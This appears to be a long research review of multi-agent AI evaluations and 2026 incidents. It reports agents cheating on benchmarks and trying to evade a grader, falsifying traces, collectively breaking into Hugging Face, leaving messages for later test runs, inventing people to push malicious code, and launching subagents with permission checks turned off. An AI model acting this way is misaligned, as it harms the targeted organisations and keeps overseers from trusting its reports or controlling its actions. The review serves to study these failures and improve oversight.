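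Neither study varied all of these things together. A direct test would be to add a warning about copying to the instructions in Vaid's setup and check whether the warning still works after an accepted cheat appears. Until someone runs that test, developers shouldn't assume that a warning that stops models from copying a strange ideology will also stop them from copying a useful shortcut.

### Mixing models from different developers

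Almost all of these groups consisted of copies of one model, so they can't show what happens when models from different companies interact. *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (El Kandoussi, 2026), an independent study, put seven models from Meta, OpenAI, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in one group chat to plan a project, usually a food delivery app with a budget of €50,000. The prompt gave each model its own label and the labels of the others, but no role.

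El Kandoussi ran 208 conversations under 12 sets of conditions. Two models from outside the group labelled each of the 13,786 messages for behaviours such as taking the lead, agreeing and making technical proposals. A label counted only if both judges applied it. This gave each agent a profile, and El Kandoussi compared the profiles using cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b list how often each of two agents showed each behaviour. If one agent leads in 60% of its messages and agrees in 20%, while another leads in 20% and agrees in 60%, the similarity is 0.24 / 0.40 = 0.6. Two agents with the same mix of behaviours score 1.

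The average similarity was 0.56 in the mixed groups and 0.85 in groups of Llama 3.3 70B copies. When agents in the mixed groups saw each other's real model names instead of neutral labels, the similarity rose to 0.77. So telling agents which models they are working with may change how they behave.

The mixed groups also included a model that the hosting service had withdrawn, so it returned only error messages. Other agents responded to this in 6 of 21 ordinary runs. They usually just remarked that the model was missing, but on five occasions they took over or reassigned its work.

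In the isolation control, where agents worked alone, only 4.2% of their messages showed any of the behaviours, compared with 64.3% in groups. This difference is limited evidence that the group changed what the models did, because an agent working alone has nobody to lead or agree with, so most of these behaviours could hardly appear. The drop in technical proposals, from 39% of messages to 4%, is better evidence, since an agent can make such proposals alone.

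El Kandoussi's comparison supports the view that groups of copies are more uniform than mixed groups, but it used copies of only one model. A stronger version would compare the mixed groups with groups of copies of each of the seven models. The study measured conversation rather than results, so it doesn't show whether the mixed groups made better plans. Nor does it show whether a mixed group would avoid the price agreements and sabotage that Anthropic saw among copies of Claude, because the models had nothing to compete for.

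### Rules and institutions as remedies

Researchers have started to test whether the rules and institutions people have long used to deal with failures like these also work for agents. Anthropic's *The political economy of multi-agent governance* (December 2026) covers five classic failures: overuse of a shared resource, a build-up of rules, poor coordination, information cascades and free riding (leaving the work to others). In an information cascade, each agent follows the choices of earlier agents instead of using what it knows itself.

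Anthropic had seen four of the five failures in its own systems, where agents work in teams of a few to thousands. Its researchers reproduced the failures under controlled conditions and tested rules, processes and incentives from research on human institutions. They are optimistic that these can help with some of the problems, at least in the short run, but describe the results as only an early hint of which remedies carry over to agents.

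The experiments start from real failures, which answers the objection that a tester invented the problem. However, Anthropic's internal systems have one operator, which can impose a rule on every agent. The experiments can therefore show whether agents cooperate better under a given rule, but not how companies that distrust each other would agree on it or enforce it.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested remedies for problems among agents that serve different people. The researchers built four environments with simulated users and everyday tasks, such as sharing a computing budget or placing a group food order, and tried models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. In all four, the group did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. Depending on the model and the task, agents stalled as teams grew, overrode other users' requests,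 or made unsupported claims about other people.

Different remedies worked for different tasks. When agents shared a budget, naming a team leader and stating the priorities clearly helped. For food orders, it helped to stop agents from ordering until they had read their messages. Paliskara and colleagues compared this second remedy with simply rerunning the failed orders, a useful control because some failures disappear by chance on a second try. Blocking early orders fixed more of the failures than rerunning did.

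These results are evidence about the simulated tasks. A single agent can't serve everyone when the users are rival companies. It is also hard to recommend any one remedy, because naming a leader helped agents share a budget, but putting a chief executive in charge made little difference to Anthropic's groups of game developers.

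## What have real incidents and deployments shown that tests had not?

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working alone on a security test found each other and began to cooperate. About 700 of them then attacked another company. Agents had already copied each other's cheating in controlled tests, but researchers had put those agents together. Incidents and deployments can reveal behaviour that no tester thought to look for, but it is much harder to determine from them what caused it.

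### The attack on Hugging Face

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest account of how the agents behaved. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", as proof. About 95% of the agents that joined the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. An estimated 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the specified weakness, so many agents had an impossible task.

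Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat, and some noticed signs of other agents. Late on 8 July, one of them posted a request for help where others could find it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on what had become an unsanctioned message board.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, which would have been enough to pass. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would read their traces and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. Much of what followed, including the attack, was an attempt to get around this check, which OpenAI wasn't using, as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell.

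The agents thought Hugging Face might hold records showing how the grader worked. They gained access to its systems on 11 July, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. Early the next day, many agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment, probably because something outside the group shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

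### What the agents were after

In July, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* described the goal as stealing test solutions. Wijk and colleagues reached a somewhat different view after looking at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The table shows the reasons that appeared in the agents' traces, and most agents had more than one.

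| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions, or other agents' traces | 89 |
| Credentials or shared infrastructure | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers | 21 |

When the analysis allowed only one main reason per agent, about 60% were mainly interested in the grader and about 30% in solutions or traces. An AI model assigned these labels, and Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check them carefully. The two reasons also overlap, since another agent's trace might reveal a solution or show how the grader worked. The finding that nearly all the agents were interested in the grader is therefore more reliable than the 60% and 30% figures.

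### What peers contributed

Only 21 of the 100 agents gave helping peers as a reason, but peers mattered more than this suggests. They supplied most of the information and tools, and much of the direction. One agent with a large budget took over notes from the agent that had started the board, then divided the work among others. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that could be traced to it.

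Some of this work required agents to risk failing their own tasks. Recruiters looked for agents that had little budget left, or that believed the grader would disqualify them anyway. When one agent hesitated over an experiment it had promised to run, another told it to honour the commitment because the result would save "hundreds". The first agent seems to have gone ahead. In an earlier experiment, a volunteer's run ended permanently, and other agents warned everyone not to repeat it.

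Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of free riding, one of the failures in Anthropic's governance experiments. This may be because a general way to fool the grader would have helped all the agents, and they lost almost nothing by sharing a discovery. Volunteers gave up more, but several reasoned that their own chance of passing was already close to zero.

The agents also developed conventions that nobody had given them. Two agents separately invented personal inboxes, and the second version spread. Agents could also veto a plan or ask others to hold off on an action. One agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a dataset. Another vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent complied. This practice worked less well when an agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none arrived.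 After some confusion about who had sent what, at least 19 agents began to sign messages cryptographically, although at least one seems to have acted on a signature without checking it.

The agents here invented their own rules during several days of work, whereas researchers supplied the rules in Anthropic's experiments. The agents used their rules mostly to run a large cheating project more efficiently, so better coordination among agents is not always good for the people responsible for them.

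The agents did little to restrain one another. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task. A few limited what they did and one refused to take part, but more often they continued. One explained, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." During the main phase, over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board joined the attack. A search of all the traces found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none tried to do so.

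The 90% can't be attributed to peer pressure without a comparison group. Wijk and colleagues had traces only from agents that had used the board, so they can't settle Anderson's doubt about whether those agents were already inclined to cheat. A researcher also told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, so the agents may have treated requests from peers as instructions.

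The agents probably didn't discover each other by chance. Agents had been using an earlier message board by 26 June. OpenAI erased it and restarted its tests on 7 July, and within about a day new agents had set up two more, the second by an agent that didn't know about the first. OpenAI has also said that agents had used such boards in training since May. This evidence doesn't show whether the behaviour came from the tasks, from training, or from both.

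### Investigating on the developer's terms

OpenAI invited the investigators for two days, then asked them back twice, for six days in total. They agreed on seven questions, covering the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and the role of the benchmark. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data came from 7 July onwards. It did not cover earlier incidents in training, or the period after 13 July, when OpenAI has said agents continued to compromise its own systems.

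Wijk and colleagues first had about 285 traces, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of a break-in. A sample chosen that way can't show how many agents used the board without attacking anyone. On their third visit, they received 1,196 traces chosen instead because the agents had used the board, which brought the total to about 1,300 after removing duplicates.

They then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. This suggested that the agents in their sample were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. Most traces had small gaps, so they estimated that the traces contained a bit over 90% of the activity.

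Agents had also falsified entries in at least 96 of the traces, or about 7%. All the cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests of the technique, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated grader, not people. The true share could be higher, because subtler falsification would be harder to spot. Anyone who relies on traces after an incident now has to consider that agents may have altered some of them.

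OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. According to Wijk and colleagues, it allowed only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in their private version, so other extracts appear as paraphrases. It also removed some figures and context about how it trained the research model. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the places they marked.

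The investigators took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that they worried their report could discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future, and that this worry affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

Most of the $400,000 was spent on reading the traces. Three people could not read over a thousand very long traces in six days, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose trace it was reading. They found no case of it lying, but could not rule that out.

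This weakens some findings more than others. The message counts come from a copy of the board, which the investigators could count and sample. The finding that agents rarely reasoned about hiding from humans comes from Sol's search of the traces, and a reader that interpreted the agents' reasoning too charitably would have produced the same result. Having people and a model from another company read the same random sample would have been a useful check.

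### Were the terms too narrow?

Critics objected to the investigation's short period, its fixed list of questions, OpenAI's right to redact, and the lack of access to the research model behind most of the attack. Some argued that an investigation isn't independent if the investigators need the company's goodwill to be invited back. Others gave OpenAI some credit for extending the visits and providing more data when the first set proved inadequate.

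METR had called for more thorough investigations before the August report. As The Decoder reported, it wanted companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. It based its case partly on a May 2026 report that documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR accepted that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

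The table compares the access METR wanted with what the investigators had at OpenAI.

| What METR wanted | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model |
| Complete traces | About 1,300, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Outside the agreed questions |
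| Experiments that remove parts of the training data | Outside the agreed questions |

The critics are right that the investigation could not determine under these terms why the agents behaved as they did. That would require the research model and evidence from its training. The terms were better suited to establishing what happened, and the investigation produced a detailed account of this within weeks.

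Anthropic has since agreed to wider terms for METR's investigation of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. Anthropic says METR will have eight weeks, with the option to extend, and access to traces from outside the period of the incidents. Staff may share confidential information with METR. But the incidents all involved instances working alone, so even a thorough investigation won't explain how a group like OpenAI's forms.

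### Messages between test runs

A smaller case of coordination came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a security challenge with seven models in July 2026. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity safeguards. Across ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations.

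Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press for its approval. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

During these tests, one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. These agents were probably all instances of Mythos 5, given its share of the unsanctioned actions.

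The episode involved far fewer agents than OpenAI's, but it undermines the basic testing assumption that each run starts fresh. If an agent in run 30 uses an account created in run 12, the two results are no longer independent. Resetting the agents' machines doesn't solve this if the agents have left something on a public website.

OpenAI's case is more extreme because tests meant to be solo contained a group of about 1,200 agents. If those agents had submitted their answers, their scores would not have measured what one agent can do alone. A developer that wants a solo baseline now has to check that each agent worked alone.

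### Watching agents outside incidents

Many agents can also share a platform without interacting much. Moltbook is a social site meant for agents, where they post and comment. *Interaction Theater* (2026) analysed about 800,000 posts and 3.5 million comments from the site. It found that 65% of comments shared no distinctive words with the post they appeared under, and only 5% were replies to other comments.

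The 65% can include relevant comments, because a comment like "I agree completely" may not repeat any distinctive words. But a model judge classed 28% of comments as spam and another 22% as off-topic, which suggests that much of the apparent discussion was empty.

The OpenAI agents' board looked very different, although the available measure isn't the same as replies on Moltbook. Wijk and colleagues counted about 25,000 messages addressed to particular recipients, against a total of around 63,000 messages that weren't files. The OpenAI agents needed information that others had, while a typical Moltbook agent gained little from reading a thread closely. The number of agents on a platform is therefore a poor guide to whether they form a group in any useful sense.

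Moltbook is also hard to interpret because researchers can see the posts but usually not the instructions owners gave their agents. If several agents seem to be planning something, their owners may have asked them to.

The AI Village, a public project by AI Digest, is smaller and easier to follow. Several agents, each with its own computer, share a chat and pursue a goal over days or weeks. For their first goal, in 2025, the agents raised around $2,000 for charity. Because the project gives agents much more time than most tests do, it can show whether they keep track of a plan or repeat each other's work over long periods. But there is only one Village, its models change over time, and viewers could write to the agents in the early months, so people may have contributed to the results.

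In *Agents of Chaos*, also from 2026, twenty researchers spent two weeks looking for failures in agents that had email, chat, file access and lasting memory. They sometimes interacted with the agents normally and sometimes tried to trick them. The eleven cases they described include agents obeying people who weren't their owners, passing unsafe practices to each other, and reporting tasks as finished when the state of the system showed otherwise.

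This method is partway between observation and a controlled test. Because the researchers put pressure on the agents, they found problems in two weeks that might have taken months to appear on their own. But they chose what to try and which cases to describe, so the eleven cases show what can go wrong and can't be used to estimate how often it happens. Moltbook, by contrast, has millions of comments to count but very little information about what led to any of them.

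### Getting from an incident to its cause

The essay *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that a harmful action doesn't by itself show that a model is misaligned, since the model may have acted for benign reasons. It uses the term "model forensics" for investigating which explanation is correct. In a group of models, a harmful action can also have causes outside the model that took it.

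The attack on Hugging Face has at least five possible causes: impossible tasks, a false belief about the grader, budgets that let some agents run for days, training to collaborate, and messages from peers. All five were present together, and the attack happened only once, so we can't compare it with a version that had no message board or one with tasks the agents could solve.

Anthropic used reruns to get around this problem in its own incidents. Its researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in the trace, sometimes after editing the evidence it saw, and checked whether its actions changed. In one incident, an internal research model stopped its attack once it realised that the target was real. It kept attacking in most of the reruns, so the original trace alone would have given too favourable a picture of the model.

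The reruns also changed Anthropic's view of Mythos 5's motives. In July, Anthropic had said that its models appeared to attack real targets because they believed they were in a simulation, which is what they had written in their reasoning. But when researchers edited Mythos 5's trace to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model's behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own words. The reasons in the table of 100 OpenAI agents are also based on the agents' own words.

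AISI's researchers also tried to recreate their incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often attacked people in simulated versions of the test, even when it said, if asked directly, that this would harm real people. These experiments help explain the attack on the software project, but not why one agent left messages for others.

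A similar experiment could measure the influence of peers in the OpenAI case. Researchers could restart an agent many times from the point in its trace just before it first read the board. Some copies would see the real board, some an empty one, and some a board where agents offered only honest help. If far more copies joined the attack after seeing the real board than after seeing the other two, its messages must have caused the increase. Repeating this for many agents would show whether the effect was general.

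That experiment would still leave out the days of replies in which the agents built their organisation. To study those replies, researchers would have to run whole groups of agents in a sealed environment, giving some groups solvable tasks and others impossible ones. Both experiments need the research model that most of the agents ran on. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that even its own researchers could not use that model.

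## What do developers' published reports say about interaction?

Anthropic's system cards from 2026 report how well copies of one model work together on search and programming tasks. Their multi-agent sections don't cover how the agents treat each other, and the groups tested include no models from other companies. The cards don't show what OpenAI, Google or Meta test or publish.

The table lists the group tests in the multi-agent sections of Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 5 (24 July 2026) and Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September 2026).

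| Card | Test | Group | What it measures | Other companies' models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | Multi-Agent BrowseComp | Team of 5 or 10, or a lead with subagents | Capability | None |
| Opus 5 | Multi-Agent ProgramBench | Team of 5, or a lead with subagents | Capability | None |
| Fable 5.1 | Multi-Agent ProgramBench | Team of 5, or a lead with subagents | Capability | None |

Elsewhere, the cards list other companies' models' scores for comparison with Claude's. They report how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5.1 each do on a programming benchmark, but not what happens when the two work on the same codebase.

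### How the agents were organised

Anthropic organised the agents in two ways. In the first, a team of agents worked on the task at the same time. Every agent had the same tools, saw the full task, and could message its teammates or stop and wait for a message. For programming tasks, each agent had its own copy of the code and could share changes with the others. In the Opus 5 tests, one member was also the lead, responsible for coordinating the team and, if needed, submitting the final answer.

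In the second arrangement, a lead agent can create any number of helpers, called subagents, at any time. The lead can check on them, delete them and keep working while they run. Subagents can message the lead and each other, but they see only the instructions the lead gives them, not the original task.

The second arrangement would suit a safety test, because a subagent may be unable to tell that its task is part of a harmful job. The narrow roles in Shen and colleagues' consultancy may have caused a similar problem. The two cards use the arrangement only to compare score, speed, token use and cost.

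Both arrangements also give every agent the same goal, so neither tests how agents work with long-lived peers that have goals of their own. In its separate August experiments, Anthropic found that agents have more trouble with such peers, but work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with clear inputs and outputs.

### Searching the web

BrowseComp asks an agent to find information that is hard to locate on the open web. A team of ten Opus 5 agents scored 93.6%, 3.1 percentage points above the best single-agent result. This reduced the share of wrong answers by about a third, from 9.5% to 6.4%.

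This comes close to a comparison with an equal budget. Each agent in a team could use up to 1 million tokens, so a team of ten could use up to 10 million, and one of the single-agent baselines also had a 10 million token limit. Equal limits don't guarantee equal use, though, and Anthropic reports that cost rose with the number of agents. The subagent arrangement is harder to match to a single agent, because a lead agent that can create any number of subagents has no fixed total budget.

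The teams were also faster than the single agent with 10 million tokens. The team of five was 5.6 times as fast and the team of ten was 5.9 times as fast, so doubling the size of the team hardly changed the speed.

A speedup of 5.6 from five agents is suspiciously high, since dividing the same work perfectly would give only 5. The token limits may explain it. A team's time depends on its slowest member, and each member could use at most 1 million tokens, while the single agent could use 10 million. The limits alone could make a team several times faster, even if it divided the work badly. A clearer test of teamwork would compare the team with five agents that have 1 million tokens each and can't communicate, using a fixed rule to choose one of their five answers.

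### Rebuilding programs

ProgramBench gives an agent a finished program and its documentation, but not its source code. The agent must write new code that behaves the same way, without using the internet or tools that recover the original code. The 200 tasks range from small utilities to large systems such as the database SQLite. Anthropic left out 34 tasks because the original programs did poorly on the hidden tests, which suggested those tests were unreliable.

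With Opus 5, a team of five reached an average pass rate of 60% on the hidden tests 2.2 times as fast as a single agent. With Fable 5.1, the team was twice as fast. With both models, the arrangement with subagents took longer than the team to reach 60% but achieved the highest final pass rate.

Each agent had the same budget, so a team of five could use 5 million tokens and the single agent only 1 million. The higher final scores therefore don't show that a group makes better use of a given budget. Both cards also plot the score against total tokens used, which is the fairer comparison. They describe the groups as reaching a given score sooner but at a higher cost. A company that cared only about cost would therefore do better with one agent for any score that one agent could reach.

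Anthropic changed how it measures time between the two cards, so the difference between 2.2 and 2 isn't evidence of a decline in teamwork. In both cards, it estimates each agent's working time from the number of tokens and the time spent using tools. In July, it took the longest of these times as the time for the group. In September, it added a rule for idle agents, under which an agent that interacts with another takes on the other's clock if that clock is further ahead.

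If one agent works for ten minutes and then sends its results to a second agent, which has been waiting and works for another ten, the user waits 20 minutes. The September method gives 20 minutes, while the longest time either agent spent working is 10. If the July figures left out waiting time, they made the groups look faster than they were.

Most of the September runs also had an unplanned mixture of two models instead of only copies of one. When Fable 5.1's safety classifiers blocked a reply, Opus 5 wrote that turn instead. This happened at least once in 72% of the runs but affected under 1% of all turns. Anthropic therefore recommends using the scores only to compare the arrangements with each other. Even that comparison could be slightly off, because a run with more agents has more turns that the classifiers might block.

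### Capability without propensity

Group capability matters for safety. If ten agents can do something dangerous that one can't, a risk threshold based on single-agent scores will be too lenient. But a higher score or a faster finish doesn't show whether the agents broke rules, misled each other or copied each other's mistakes.

Anthropic may already have some of this information. After the BrowseComp runs, it used a Claude model and an automated pipeline to look for cases where the answer had leaked, and counted those answers as wrong so that they wouldn't inflate the score. But it doesn't report in the multi-agent section how many cases there were, or whether they were more common for teams than for single agents. Reporting both rates would take almost no extra work and would give readers evidence about how the agents behave.

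A similar check is possible with ProgramBench, which prohibits certain methods. A tester could search the traces for an agent that used one, then see whether its teammates objected, ignored it or built on the result. This would be worth checking in a team that shares code, because in Vaid's experiments, seeing a teammate's accepted cheat greatly increased cheating.

The September card contains one observation about how agents manage other agents. While monitoring its own staff's use of the model, Anthropic found cases where the model launched subagents with their permission checks turned off, so the subagents could take certain actions without the approval normally required. It also found cases where the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Anthropic says all of this behaviour was aimed at finishing the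 user's task and occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses from the model).

That is a low rate, but a long job can involve hundreds of completions. If the rate were exactly 0.01% and cases occurred independently, a job with 500 completions would have about a 5% chance of containing at least one case. The real figure could be much lower, since 0.01% is an upper limit for all these behaviours together and several cases may come from the same job. A rate per job would give a company a better idea of what to expect, particularly if it separated jobs with subagents from those without.

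Vending-Bench Arena comes closer to studying how agents treat each other. It is a competitive version of Vending-Bench, a test from the company Andon Labs that measures how well an agent runs a simulated vending business. In Arena, several agents run rival businesses, so the test can show whether they form cartels, lie to competitors or threaten them, as well as how much money they make. Neither the July nor the September card lists Vending-Bench in its contents.

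### Where risk assessment starts

The focus on single models comes partly from how Anthropic assesses risk. Anthropic says it begins by evaluating the capabilities of individual models. It uses the results in a system card for each release and in a periodic Risk Report that covers all of its models at the time.

A finding about how Opus 5 behaves alongside Fable 5 would not fit well in either model's card. The Risk Report covers both models, so it is a better place for the finding. But if its evidence starts with tests of one model at a time, the report could still miss a problem that appears only when the two models interact.

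The phrase "begins with" leaves room for other evidence to change the assessment. In July, Anthropic rated the overall risk from misaligned models as very low. By September, it had raised this to low, citing greater uncertainty after the incidents in its cybersecurity tests. Those incidents involved agents working alone, but an incident involving a group could presumably affect the assessment in the same way. The drawback of relying on incidents for this evidence is that they have to happen first.

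### Do the cards contain almost no multi-agent evaluation?

In August 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation among AI systems, said that system cards contain almost no multi-agent evaluation. This slightly understates the capability testing in Anthropic's Opus 5 card, which had already been published. About six of the card's more than 190 pages are about groups of agents, and they cover two benchmarks, several arrangements and a comparison with single agents.

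The statement looks fair as a description of propensity tests. Neither the July nor the September card has a heading for group behaviour in its alignment chapter, where Anthropic reports on matters such as dishonesty and cooperation with misuse. The multi-agent sections contain no relevant results either, though some could appear under a broader heading, such as the automated behavioural audit. Anthropic published its experiments on collusion and sabotage after the July card and before the September one, so the September card could have included a short version of one of them.

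The September card did little to address the criticism. It dropped the group version of BrowseComp and kept only ProgramBench, in about five of its more than 200 pages.

The November card, for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, may differ in treating groups of agents as a matter of behaviour as well as performance. Mowshowitz's (2026) review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, follows the card's numbering and gives section 6.5.6, among the alignment results, the heading "The Anti-Swarm". A swarm usually means a large group of agents. But a heading is thin evidence, and it doesn't establish how many agents took part, whether any came from another company, or what they did.

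A model's awareness that it is being tested could also affect any propensity result in that card. Anthropic's reviewers looked for signs inside the model that it was treating the situation as a test and letting this affect a substantive choice. They found strong signs in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The essay's main complaint is that the card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes what the model does.

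The problem could be worse in a group. If each of five agents independently had a 43% chance of acting on such a suspicion, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − 0.57⁵ ≈ 0.94

or 94%. Copies of one model in the same scenario are unlikely to be independent, so the true figure would probably be lower. But a single suspicious agent can tell the others, and a card that reports a well-behaved group should say how often that happened.

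### The case for the developers

Developers have reasonable grounds for publishing less about groups than about single models. There is no agreed test of group behaviour. ProgramBench uses hidden tests to produce a score, but there is no agreed way to score how a group resolves, for example, a dispute over a shared file. Results also depend on the harness, the instructions and the other members, so a developer that chose its own scenario could easily make its model look good or bad. If each developer chose a different scenario, readers might compare numbers that measure different things.

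Timing is another difficulty, because a card describes one model at its release. Anthropic followed its cards of 24 July and 1 September with the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced its next models on 9 November. These four releases came within about 15 weeks. A group test in the July card could not have included the later models or a rival's unreleased one, but a user might combine them all by the end of the year.

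These objections apply more strongly to a complete account of group behaviour than to a modest one. A developer can't test every mixture of models, but it can test copies of its own model together, as Anthropic already does to measure speed. It could run the same scenario for each release and publish the instructions, so that readers could at least compare one card with the next. There is no agreed test partly because developers don't publish any. If they did, other researchers could criticise and improve them.

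Developers can also update a card after release. On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had given the alignment risk as "low" when the full assessment was "very low". It also corrected its description of how it graded one benchmark, and listed both changes at the front of the card. A developer could use the same kind of dated list to add results when a new model changes the groups of models that its older ones are likely to interact with.

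## What should the record of a multi-model test contain?

The record of a multi-model test should let someone who wasn't there repeat the test, judge how strong the evidence is, and tell when the result no longer applies. No commonly used format does all of this for a group of models. Most describe one model or one product, and the best-known format for agents that interact with other companies' agents is closer to an advert than a test record.

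### What existing formats offer

Most AI documentation is based on the model card. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers publish this one- or two-page document with each trained model. They suggested nine headings: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats. Factors are conditions that may affect how well the model works, such as the age, gender or skin type of the people it is used on.

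Mitchell and colleagues want model cards to give results for combinations of factors, because separate results can hide a problem. They give the example of a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The company hired women as secretaries and Black people for factory work, so the judges saw no discrimination, but the secretaries were all white and the factory workers were all men. The idea carries over well to groups of models, since a model might do well with each of two partners separately but badly with both together. A tester could treat the other agents as one more factor, but the model card template has no heading for them.

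Reward Reports handle change better. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues designed them for systems that keep learning or get regular updates (*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). The last of the six sections covers maintenance: how often the designers will revisit the report, which events should trigger an earlier update, and a changelog of what they changed and why. Gilbert and colleagues argue that a series of model cards would not be enough, because model cards leave out the designers' assumptions and how a deployed system changes its surroundings. Those surroundings can include other agents, but a Reward Report still centres on one system.

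*Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues, 2023) maps which datasets, models and applications depend on which others. In March 2023, the map had 262 of these assets from 63 organisations, linked by 356 dependencies. One link showed that Microsoft's search engine Bing relied on GPT-4. Such a map can help predict correlated failures, because it shows which products share a model. But a link means only that one asset was needed to build another, so two rival companies' agents can bargain with each other without any link between them.

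The agent card comes from the Agent2Agent protocol, a standard that lets agents from different companies pass work to each other. Google released the protocol in April 2025, and more than 150 organisations supported it a year later, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). An agent's operator publishes the card as a small file at a fixed web address, where other agents can find it and decide whether to use the agent.

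*We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) reports that version 1.0 of the card has 14 fields. Eight are required: name, description, interfaces, version, capabilities, input formats, output formats and skills. "Capabilities" covers technical features, such as whether the agent can stream its replies. Under "skills", the operator describes what the agent can do. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for software builders, compares the examples in that field to product copy.

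The card has no field for the underlying model, for test results or for past behaviour. This is deliberate, since the protocol assumes that an agent's model, tools, memory and plans stay hidden from the agents it works with. Operators can sign their cards, but Guirao Aguilera and colleagues point out that a signature only shows who published a card and that nobody has altered it, so the card's claims may still be false.

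Practitioners consulted for *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) asked for a different kind of agent card, one that lists what an agent interacts with, how autonomous it is, and evidence that it has only the access it needs. Such a card would supply part of the record of a multi-model test, but it would describe an agent rather than the test itself.

### Which fields a group needs

A record needs a field for anything that could change the result if altered, and for anything a reader needs to judge the evidence. Applying this rule to the tests described so far gives eleven fields.

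The record should start with the exact model versions and settings, including the framework, which is the software around each model. Emde and colleagues found that changing the framework moved scores almost as much as changing the model, and their testing tool automatically saves the state of the code and the version of every software package. The record should then describe the mixture of models and their roles. *AGENT-O* (Li and Tao, 2026), a format for describing health agents, usefully separates a model's role (such as reviewer) from its version and from its deployment, which is the particular copy that ran, with its provider, date of access and settings.

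Researchers often leave these details out. Li and Tao had a model score 279 papers on health agents for completeness. It found gaps in how 84.6% of the papers described the system's architecture and in how 25.8% described the evaluation. The papers came from two earlier surveys, so the percentages may not hold for the whole field.

The record should also contain the full text of the instructions, since Vaid traced a large rise in cheating to one sentence in them. It should include whatever the agents learned about each other, such as the names of the other models.

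Three more fields record the channels, permissions and shared resources through which the agents could affect one another. Testers should list both the channels the agents were given and those they found themselves. A list of only the intended channels would have left out the message board that OpenAI's agents set up.

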